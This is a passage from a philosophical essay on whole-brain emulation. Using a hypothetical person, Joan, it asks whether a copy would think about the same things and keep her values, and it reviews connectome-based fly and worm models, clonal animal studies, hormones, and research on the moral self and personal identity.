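Even a conscious duplicate might not have thoughts about the same things as Joan. Hauskeller notes that two works of art can be indistinguishable as objects and still be about different things. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands near a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that its words meant nothing, because it hadn't learned them by talking with other people about things in the world. He didn't see how it could have any thoughts.

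Suppose the lightning makes a Swamp-Joan instead, and she writes "Dear Alan". If Davidson is right, the name refers to nobody, and she can't care about Alan because she can't think about him. Yet if she saw him fall into a creek, she would risk drowning to wade in after him, which makes it hard to believe that she has no values.

History surely matters to reference. If Alan has an identical twin, a photograph is of Alan rather than the twin because Alan stood in front of the camera, and the picture alone can't show that. Likewise, nothing in Swamp-Joan's head connects her tenderness to Alan rather than his twin. But this shows only that she isn't yet attached to Alan in particular. She may still be disposed to become attached to a man like him as soon as she begins to deal with him. Her dislike of pain seems to need even less history, if she can feel pain. Chalmers thinks it implausible that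 the distant past could affect present experience except by leaving some trace in a creature's physical structure. So Swamp-Joan probably has some values from her first minute, although it may take her a while to care about anyone in particular.

An emulation made from a scan is in a better position, because its resemblance to Joan was caused by Joan's own brain. Alan shaped that brain over a lifetime, the scanner recorded the result, and the engineers built the emulation from the record. If Alan had been a different man, the emulation would have been different too. People constantly acquire thoughts through such chains. A schoolchild can admire Florence Nightingale without having met her, because writers passed the name on from people who had. A strict follower of Davidson might insist that the emulation must learn its words for itself. But if photocopying a letter can preserve the meaning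 of "Alan", it would be strange if copying a brain into a working model could not.

Suppose a random-number generator happens to produce a file bit-for-bit identical to the scan of Joan. Engineers run both files on identical computers with identical inputs, and both programs write the same letter. On Davidson's view, only the program from the scan could be writing to Alan, even though the software is the same. A functionalist who defines mental states purely by what goes on inside the system has to say that both programs are writing to Alan or that neither is. One who also counts causal links with the outside world as part of a state's role can agree with Davidson that the two differ.

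The emulation will believe "Alan is my brother", and if it isn't Joan, that belief may be false. But it can still think about the right man and want him to be well. The replica built from Joan's letters also gets the name "Alan" from her, so it doesn't share Swamp-Joan's difficulty, but it may have nothing in it that functions as caring.

### What behaviour can show

If an emulation copies Joan's causal organisation accurately, it will do what she would do in the same circumstances. The rule *F*, which gives its next state, has no separate term for whether the emulation feels anything. So whether or not it is conscious, it will tell a patient's family the truth, complain of a headache and insist that it is conscious.

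Feelings can still affect behavior. Joan's pain causes her limp if it is a brain process or works through one, and the emulation reproduces the step from that process to the limp. Whether it also reproduces the pain is disputed. The emulation would miss a cause of the limp only if a soul intervened in the brain, as Swinburne believes.

Hauskeller thinks whether an emulation would have a mind is an empirical question that we can't answer until someone builds one and sees what happens. But Chalmers points out that we already know the patient with the switch in her head would report that nothing had changed. She would report this whether he was right or wrong. Brain measurements don't solve the problem either. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that no theory of consciousness is developed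 enough for any measurement of consciousness to be trustworthy. Even if one were, she adds, a test that worked on human brains might not work on machines.

The dispute therefore matters most for how people ought to treat an emulation. If it is conscious, switching it off might wrong someone, and running it in misery certainly would. Anyone who only wants to predict whether it will defend the marsh at a planning inquiry can ignore consciousness and ask how accurate the copy is. Godfrey-Smith and Cao make a prediction about accuracy that engineers could test. If silicon or software can't match what living cells do, an emulation should start to behave differently from Joan.

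## Whether a map of the neurons fixes behaviour

An emulation of Joan can be accurate only if the scan captures whatever in her brain determines what she does. Many people who map brains hope the connectome will be nearly enough. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault recalls the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's slogan, "I am my connectome." In a 2012 public debate, J. Anthony Movshon told Seung that someone who knew how all of a brain's neurons connect still wouldn't understand how it produces thought and behaviour. Neuroscientists still disagree about this, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

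Movshon's objection is about understanding the brain, but an engineer might be able to copy a brain without understanding it, just as a clerk can photocopy a contract in a language he can't read. The copy would have to be complete, though, and a connectome leaves out a good deal.

### What a connectome records

To make a connectome, researchers stain a dead brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first version of a whole fly brain's connectome. The result is a table *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The fly's table has about 139,000 rows and as many columns. Most of its entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons never touch.

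The table doesn't give the strength of a synapse, the delay before it acts, or the electrical properties that determine how readily a cell fires. Eve Marder, who studies small nerve circuits, told The Transmitter that fly connectomes also lack electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to another, so they may be missing many pathways. Researchers can slice a brain only once, so the table can't show how the brain's connections change with experience. A connectome therefore contains part of a brain's state *s* and very little of *F*, the rule that gives the next state.

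With the same connectome, a cell may or may not fire depending on how strong its synapses are. Suppose ten excitatory synapses and eight inhibitory ones act on a cell at the same moment, and the cell fires if excitation exceeds inhibition by at least one unit. If every synapse has a strength of one unit, the total is 10 − 8 = 2, and the cell fires. If each inhibitory synapse instead has a strength of 1.5 units, the total is 10 − (8 × 1.5) = −2, and the cell does not fire.

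This kind of error doesn't average out. If each inhibitory synapse were half a unit too strong or too weak at random, the eight errors would typically add up to about 1.4 units (0.5 × √8), compared with 4 units when they all go the same way. For a cell with 8,000 inhibitory synapses, random errors would add up to about 45 units and systematic ones to 4,000. So engineers might get most of Joan's synapses slightly wrong at random and still produce a good emulation, but one false assumption about a whole class of synapses could ruin it.

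### Predicting what a fly's neurons do

The most encouraging results come from a model that makes a very crude assumption of this sort. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, drifts back towards rest if they are too weak, and fires and resets if they push it past a threshold. All neurons have the same properties, and all synapses have the same strength. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on a computer's prediction of which chemical the neuron releases. The researchers didn't train the model to do anything, and they adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts, while a resting neuron must rise by 7 millivolts to fire.

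When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. They then shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping their overall distribution the same. The motor neuron responded in every run with the real connectome but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. So the response depended on how strong the fly's particular connections were.

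Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, many of which used light to switch particular neurons on or off, and 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about which types of cell make a fly extend its proboscis, and 92 of those types don't. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 87% of them. Better evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it picked out did make flies extend the proboscis, although it missed four others. On the other 58 predictions, it was right 84% of the time.

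Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that one group of taste neurons would keep flies from extending the proboscis, except when the sugar signal was strong, even though researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Experiments confirmed both results. The model also predicted that a group of touch neurons would hardly excite a neuron that triggers grooming, and recordings confirmed this. Their 78 direct synapses onto that neuron would suggest strong excitation, but they apparently have little effect because the touch neurons also excite cells that inhibit it.

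The failures fit what the model omits. Its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, so it can't show what happens when one inhibitory cell stops another from inhibiting a third. It also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse. It doesn't represent hunger or any other internal state. The model predicts short paths from a sense organ to a movement well, but these are very different from Joan's decision to tell a patient the truth.

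In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues started with the wiring and used training to find the missing connection strengths. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Since cells of the same type shared their settings, only 734 numbers remained unknown. The team found these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without any recordings from flies. They did this 50 times and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Between them, the models correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light coming on or going off for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also identified the fly's well-known motion detectors.

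The wiring did not fully determine how cells in the 50 models responded. All the models had the same connectome and had learned the same task, but one type of cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies, responded to downward motion in some models and had no preferred direction in others. The models in which it responded to upward motion were only slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297, against 5.316 for those in which it responded to downward motion. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the connectome but chose the 734 numbers at random, the models still predicted cells' preference for light or dark well, but predicted their responses to motion poorly.

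This method works only if someone knows what the circuit is for. Detecting motion is a safe guess for that part of a fly, but nobody could write down the task that Joan's brain performs when she weighs candour against kindness. Engineers could train her emulation to make the choices they expected of her, but they would learn nothing new about what she values from those choices.

Evidence also suggests that such models are less reliable for individual cells. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from the fly's visual system and found that cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond similarly. Clandinin told The Transmitter that the simulations might give a "sketch" of what a brain area does. That may be enough to help a neuroscientist choose the next experiment, but emulating a particular person requires more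 detail.

The female fly map behind Shiu's model covers only the brain. A newer map, of a male fly, includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A preprint described it in 2025, and its release by the Janelia Research Campus led to a burst of demonstrations on social media in September 2026. People connected the map to a robot, to Minecraft and to Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the connectome didn't carry signals all the way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of its vision and could play only the track it was trained on. The map is still useful because a model can now send commands to a virtual body through the cells a real fly uses. Mineault says that getting this to work with the connectome intact is still a research problem.

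### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and then eating. Soon afterwards the company published an explanation of how the fly worked, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined the brain model to parts that other laboratories had published. Philip Shiu, who had led the work on the model, was by then Eon's head of engineering.

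| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Activity in the brain | Shiu's model, based on the connectome |
| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen's model, with little influence on what the fly does |
| Choice of when to walk, turn, groom or eat | A few output neurons in the brain model, linked to the body by rules that Eon set by hand |
| Movements of the legs and joints | Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
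| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints |

Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between brain and body. For instance, virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and if the activity reaches certain output neurons, the grooming controller takes over. Two pairs of neurons steer the simulated fly, and another type sets its forward speed. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, and they work in groups.

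Eon Systems compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict a lot about the car without simulating its engine. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but Eon claimed to have uploaded the brain, and a car's movements reveal very little about how its driver's brain works. Because the controllers can already produce walking, the fly would walk convincingly whatever sent the signal to go forward. Shiu's earlier work with real flies is better evidence for the brain model, and the video adds hardly anything to it.

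Eon conceded most of this, so "uploaded" was the wrong word even by its own account. It called the visual activity "decorative" and said that it had chosen the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. It acknowledged that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and said that nobody should take the results as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu says it is fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on the visual system, told the magazine that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

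### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A group at the University of Washington showed how easily a simulated animal can behave realistically with the wrong brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. The worm has no legs, moves by wriggling, and has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Yet the combined animal walked like a real fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

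Let *x* be the position and movement of the fly's legs, and *w* the activity of the worm's neurons. At each step the simulation computes

*w*(new) = *W*(*w*, *Rx*)
force on the legs = *D*(*w*(new)).

*R* randomly connects 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about a knee might arrive at a neuron that normally detects a smell. *W* is the worm's network, with connection strengths based on its synapse counts. *D*, the motor decoder, is an artificial neural network that turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the legs. Brunton and colleagues fixed *R* and *W* in advance and trained only *D*, using deep reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error that rewarded *D* whenever the legs moved like those of real flies.

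Training *D* was enough because the worm's network only has to produce different activity at different moments in a step. *D* can then learn which force to apply at each moment. As the legs move, the sensors drive the worm's neurons, whose activity rises and falls with each step. Nothing about the worm's wiring has to suit walking. Engineers use the same method in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network as it is and train only the part that reads its activity. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, although they report no run with one. The reviewers at *eLife* judged the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

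Bayes' rule shows what this means for anyone testing an emulation. Let *M* be the hypothesis that a model works in the way the animal does, and *B* the observation that it behaves like the animal. Then

odds of *M* after seeing *B* = odds of *M* before × P(*B* | *M*) / P(*B* | not *M*).

If training would produce the behaviour 99% of the time with the right mechanism and 98% of the time with a wrong one, the ratio is about 1.01, and seeing the behaviour should hardly change anyone's mind about the mechanism. Shiu's result with sugar is much more informative about wiring, since the motor neuron responded in all the runs with the real connection strengths and in only 1% of the runs with shuffled strengths. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that modellers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviours.

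Suppose engineers scan Joan's brain, run the result, and train a decoder to turn its activity into sentences like those in her letters. The decoder might write perfect letters to Alan, but one trained on a stranger's brain, or a worm's, might write them just as well. In that case, Joan's candour would come from the decoder rather than the simulated brain. The engineers could check by swapping in the wrong brain and seeing whether the letters changed. They could also ask about situations the letters never mention, such as the dying patient she lied to.

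*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also requires an emulation to reproduce a brain's internal workings. It calls a model that only has to match the brain's outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, the digital sphinx doesn't emulate a fly, even if it walks well.

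### One wiring diagram, many patterns of activity

The sphinx shows that different wiring can support the same behaviour. One wiring diagram can also support different activity. Marder's best-known work is on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how strongly its cells affect one another, which favours some of its possible circuits over others. A complete map of the ganglion would show all the connections but not which of them were dominant at a given moment. Joan's brain also uses neuromodulators, and a scan that missed them might look the same whether she had just slept well or just finished a double shift.

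The most direct test of a whole wiring diagram uses the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose connectome was first published in 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 live worms while recording the others (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, allowing for both direct and indirect routes between neurons.

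Pairs of neurons that the wiring-based simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others, but the overall agreement was poor. Some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost nothing, and many directly connected pairs didn't respond at all. Randi and colleagues measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and got a value below zero. The agreement stayed poor even after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to match their recordings.

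One reason is that neurons also signal to each other outside the wiring. They can release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons don't touch and sometimes produce a response in under a second. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted activity somewhat better. Neuropeptides can even reverse the effect an engineer would predict from a synapse alone. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

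These results are consistent with a worm's behaviour depending on its physical structure, because neuropeptides and their receptors are physical too, and a full neuron configuration would include them. The simulation also relied on simplifying assumptions about how the cells work, which may explain some of its errors. But the atlas does show that a synapse count and a standard model of a neuron are not enough, even for an animal with 302 neurons.

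In principle, the gap could remain even if neurons signalled only through their wiring. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied pairs of artificial networks. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stood for a real brain. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different settings for its cells and synapses. They found that the shared connections were often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. In a talk listed on the seminar site World Wide, Beiran adds that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

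Lappalainen and colleagues found further reason for hope in a similar test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They rebuilt each network from its wiring and its task, then compared the activity of individual neurons in the original and the copy. The typical correlation was 0.85 when each neuron had only 10% of its possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely wired, so an engineer with Joan's connectome and a fair estimate of her synaptic strengths might build a close copy. However, these networks had no hormones, and the researchers knew exactly what task each network performed.

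### Mice and people

Nobody has yet mapped all the neurons and connections in a mammal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest detailed map of mouse tissue in September 2025 covered a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contained some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Researchers had identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104.

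Researchers recorded activity from many of the mouse sample's cells before slicing the tissue. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that the dataset matches wiring to activity for nearly 12,000 neurons. Learning how a cell's appearance under the microscope relates to what it does requires such data, which are rare.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Some groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computers, but they used simplified cells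 to test the hardware and didn't copy anyone's brain.

Those obstacles are mostly about money and engineering. Recording activity is harder, because it has to happen while the brain is alive. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The most anyone has recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of its brain, using a method too slow to catch many individual signals. In people, researchers can record only from very small areas, during medical treatment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap between mapping and recording to last for the foreseeable future.

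They therefore propose to learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then apply this to maps of larger brains. If this works, engineers could one day run Joan's connectome without having recorded most of her neurons. The wiring would be hers, but the engineers would have estimated many of the connection strengths and cell properties from other brains, some of them not human. To that extent, they would be filling in her pattern from partial records, as the builder of the replica fills it in from her letters.

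## Whether an accurate copy would keep the person's values

Suppose engineers overcome these problems and start an emulation that has Joan's full neuron configuration and the right rule for updating it. When it starts, it is disposed to choose exactly as she would. After that, its life will differ from hers, and its values may come to differ too.

### What a copy does and what it tends to do

The course of a mind is the exact sequence of states it passes through, including each thought and word. Its dispositions are what it tends to do in situations of a given kind. Joan's candour is a disposition, while what she said to a patient last Tuesday is part of her mind's course.

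A tiny error can change the course almost at once. Suppose the emulation starts one part in a million away from Joan, and the difference grows as *e*ᵗ, with *t* in seconds. It reaches full size when

10⁻⁶ × *e*ᵗ = 1, so *t* = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 seconds.

A scan a thousand times more precise would delay this by only about 7 seconds (ln 1,000). The growth rate is invented, but with any steady exponential growth, better scans add very little delay.

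After 14 seconds, Joan may be humming while the emulation thinks about lunch, but their characters need not have changed. Similarly, two runs of a climate model that start from slightly different weather will differ on whether it rains on a particular day, but July will still be warmer than January in both.

Someone comparing Joan with the emulation therefore has to look at many choices. If Joan and the emulation each have a 95% chance of telling the truth in a hard case, the number of truthful answers each gives in 100 cases will typically vary by about 2 (√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2), and their totals will typically differ by about 3. Totals of 96 and 92 would not be evidence that one is more honest than the other, but totals of 95 and 60 would be.

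The course of a person's life can also change their dispositions. Perhaps Joan joined her religious order because she got talking to a nun on a delayed train. An emulation of her that caught an earlier train would have been just as open to conversion, but it might not have joined and might still be writing to Alan. So two accurate copies could end up with different values.

### Noise in the brain

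Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepts that a mind could run on a machine but argues that a replica of a particular person would drift from the original. Neurons respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, and he cites research suggesting that this noise helps people make quick decisions and think creatively, so a good emulation would need it too. But some findings suggest that the brain's noise is "pink", which means that its slow fluctuations are stronger than its fast ones. Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as wild, meaning that extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would predict, and each one affects later events at unpredictable intervals. If the original and the replica are both subject to this, Shores writes, they could "veer off wildly", and the attempt to copy someone might produce an entirely different person.

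The original would drift too. Suppose each day's noise moves Joan's character and the emulation's by independent random steps of typical size *d*. After 100 days, each is about 10*d* from Joan as she was at the scan, and they are about 14*d* from each other. The emulation has moved no further from the scanned Joan than Joan has. Wild noise would change these figures, but the two would still be equally likely to drift any given distance. So if noise is enough to destroy the emulation's values, it should be destroying everyone's, yet people often keep much the same character for decades. The evidence that the noise is wild is also weak, since pink noise need not contain extreme events and Shores takes his examples of them from the stock market.

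He also asks what would count as a faithful copy of a slot machine. A casino owner would want a copy with the same odds. Its results wouldn't match the original's, but if they did, the copy would be predictable, which a slot machine shouldn't be. Likewise, the emulation should have Joan's tendencies, including whatever makes her lie to a certain kind of dying patient, but its next thought doesn't need to be the same as hers.

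The reply assumes that the emulation's noise is of the right kind and amount. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, whose 2008 plan for brain emulation Shores criticises, suggest using computer-generated random numbers for the noise. If engineers added too little noise, the emulation might be more rigid than Joan from the start, but that would be a mistake in *F*, not drift.

### Animals with the same genes

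Biologists have tested how far a shared starting pattern, in this case the genome, fixes behaviour. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 paper on an experiment in which 40 inbred female mice lived together for three months in a large enclosure. Antennas recorded where each mouse went. The researchers gave each mouse a score, which was higher the more evenly it covered the whole enclosure.

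The variance in the mice's cumulative scores rose 22-fold between the first quarter of the experiment and the last. Because the scores added up over four periods, the variance would have risen 16-fold even if the mice had merely kept their initial differences. However, a mouse's early score didn't reliably predict how its score would grow, so new differences did emerge. Mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation (a correlation of 0.46). *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and again found growing differences, as some went on exploring widely while others settled down.

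Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in ordinary cages. The enclosure mice differed more from one another in how they explored, in the thickness of the motor cortex and in how many new neurons survived, but not in body weight or metabolism. Experience therefore seems to have made their brains and behaviour more individual.

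Mice raised in a group may differ because they affect one another. The Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care, allows a stricter test. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 94 of them. Some lived alone from birth, and others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks the researchers measured how far each fish swam in four trials. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation, and the fish raised alone differed from one another as much as the rest did.

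These differences may begin before birth. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for about 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These early differences predicted behaviour ten weeks later and widened with time.

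*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, complicates this result. It tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks and exposed some to the smell of a predator. The identity of a fish's mother explained about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and other differences between individuals explained only 6%. For time spent near a refuge, the figures were 2% and 27%. The mothers were also clones, and a mother's behavior didn't predict that of her young. Mothers apparently passed on something other than genes, perhaps hormones or nutrients in the egg. The predator's smell made the fish slower and more inclined to hide, but individuals differed from one another as much as before.

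Researchers have traced one such difference in fruit flies to the wiring of the brain. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, watched flies walk back and forth between two black stripes they could not reach. Some walked almost straight and others wandered, and each fly kept its style for days. A group of visual neurons connects the two sides of the brain, and chance during development makes their wiring more lopsided in some flies than in others. The more lopsided the wiring, the straighter the fly walked. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the correlation disappeared.

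A genome is a pattern too, but these experiments show that it doesn't determine even how fast a fish swims. A clone of Joan grown from one of her cells might have no interest in marshes. The experiments are much weaker evidence about emulations, because a scan of an adult brain would record the results of chance and experience up to that day, including any lopsided wiring. No one has yet started two animals from the same brain, so we don't know how quickly their dispositions would diverge. The mouse results suggest that small differences in what a copy does could build up by changing what it experiences. But Laskowski and colleagues found that a molly's behaviour predicted its future behaviour better as it grew older, which suggests that copies of a 58-year-old would diverge more slowly than copies of a newborn. None of these experiments tested choices between values such as candour and kindness.

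### What the body contributes

An emulation also needs a body, or signals that stand in for one. Joan's hormones are part of the input *i* to her brain, and body chemistry can affect what people do. An overactive thyroid can make a patient anxious and irritable until doctors treat it. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, and often stop when they reduce the dose.

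Hormones can affect behaviour in ways people don't expect. Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues, in *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour* (2010), gave about 120 women either testosterone or a placebo before a game in which they divided money with a stranger. The women who received testosterone made fairer offers on average, but those who believed they had received it made less fair offers, whether or not they had.

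It is debatable whether any of this changes values. A man who gambles away his savings and is horrified by it may care about his family as much as ever. The drug has changed his choices, but he condemns them on reflection. If he took the drug for ten years and came to regard thrift as timid, his values would have changed too.

Brain damage can change how a person makes moral judgments. Frontotemporal dementia often damages the front of the brain before it seriously affects memory. According to *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, patients with the behavioural form of the disease judge moral dilemmas mainly by outcomes, with less empathy and less sense of conflict. The review attributes this to a social and emotional deficit, not to a general failure of planning and control. These patients can still work out what an action will lead to,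 but harm to other people troubles them less.

This is good evidence that a person's values depend on the state of her brain, which favours the view that an accurate copy would start with them. The evidence about hormones suggests that those values could later change, because the body engineers choose for Joan's copy would partly determine its temperament. They might copy her brain perfectly but supply it with the chemistry of someone who is always rested, fed and free from pain. The emulation would remember how it feels to be frightened at the end of a double shift, but would never feel that way again, and its sympathy for frightened patients might weaken.

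### Moral change and perceived identity

Alan's willingness to accept the emulation as his sister may depend more on its values than on its memories. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most essential to identity. Participants considered moral traits the most essential and memory fairly important, especially memory of emotional events and of one's own life. They considered perception about as unimportant as physical traits.

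Those experiments dealt with imagined changes, but *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) examined real ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, the study recruited 248 people whose relatives had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement. Damage to moral faculties did the most to make patients seem no longer themselves, and frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect of the three diseases. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the analysis accounted for other changes.

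A survey of relatives can't show that the moral change caused the sense of strangeness, and people may be more willing to call someone a stranger if he has started lying to them. But *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, a study of people caring for a husband or wife with dementia, also found no correlation between the partner's memory problems and how much the carer felt the relationship had continued.

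Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the original finding in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, moral change disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does, even when the change is for the better. The effect is weaker, and sometimes absent, in people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies confuse identity with similarity. When someone says that a man who has turned cruel is "not the same person", she may mean only that he is very different, as Alan does when he complains about Joan's conversion. *The moral self and moral duties* tested this by asking people what they would owe to a patient who lost either memories or moral conscience in an imagined brain transplant. Duties seem a better test, because a man can change a great deal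 and still be the one his wife made her vows to. The answers suggested that people were tracking identity at least in part, although, as the article notes, its design can't fully separate identity from similarity. The study also can't show that people's judgments about identity are correct, since if animalism is true, a patient who has lost his moral conscience is still the same person.

The findings do bear on what engineers should check. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. When asked what would convince them that a brain still held the information critical for identity and most long-term memories, 17 of 21 chose evidence that its connections could be traced. Someone who shared the relatives' priorities would also want to know whether the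 brain still held whatever made its owner honest, which may depend partly on chemistry that a wiring map omits.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his values without any damage or copying. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to let him keep the land.

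On nearly every view of persons, the man who asks is the man to whom she made the promise. He is the same animal with the same brain, and a chain of memories and intentions links him to his youth. Parfit can accept this. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, and he thinks that when it has grown weak, we can naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. This makes sense of the wife's position, since she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

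Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. The wife can answer that her husband asked for this promise so that he couldn't release her later. A more serious problem is that the arrangement gives the young man authority over the older one only because he came first. A cruel young landlord who feared that age would soften him could bind his wife in the same way. It seems to matter why the nobleman lost his ideals. He has a reason his younger self would have respected if he has learned that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants, but not if he has simply grown used to a comfortable life.

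Joan could make similar arrangements before her scan. She might put her house in trust for the marsh, so that no emulation could sell it without Alan's agreement. Unlike the nobleman, she could also store the scan so that Alan can restart it in thirty years and ask what she thinks. The restarted Joan could tell Alan reliably what she used to value, but she would be a poor judge of whether the emulation had been right to change its mind, because she would have learned nothing in those thirty years.

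### Many copies in competition

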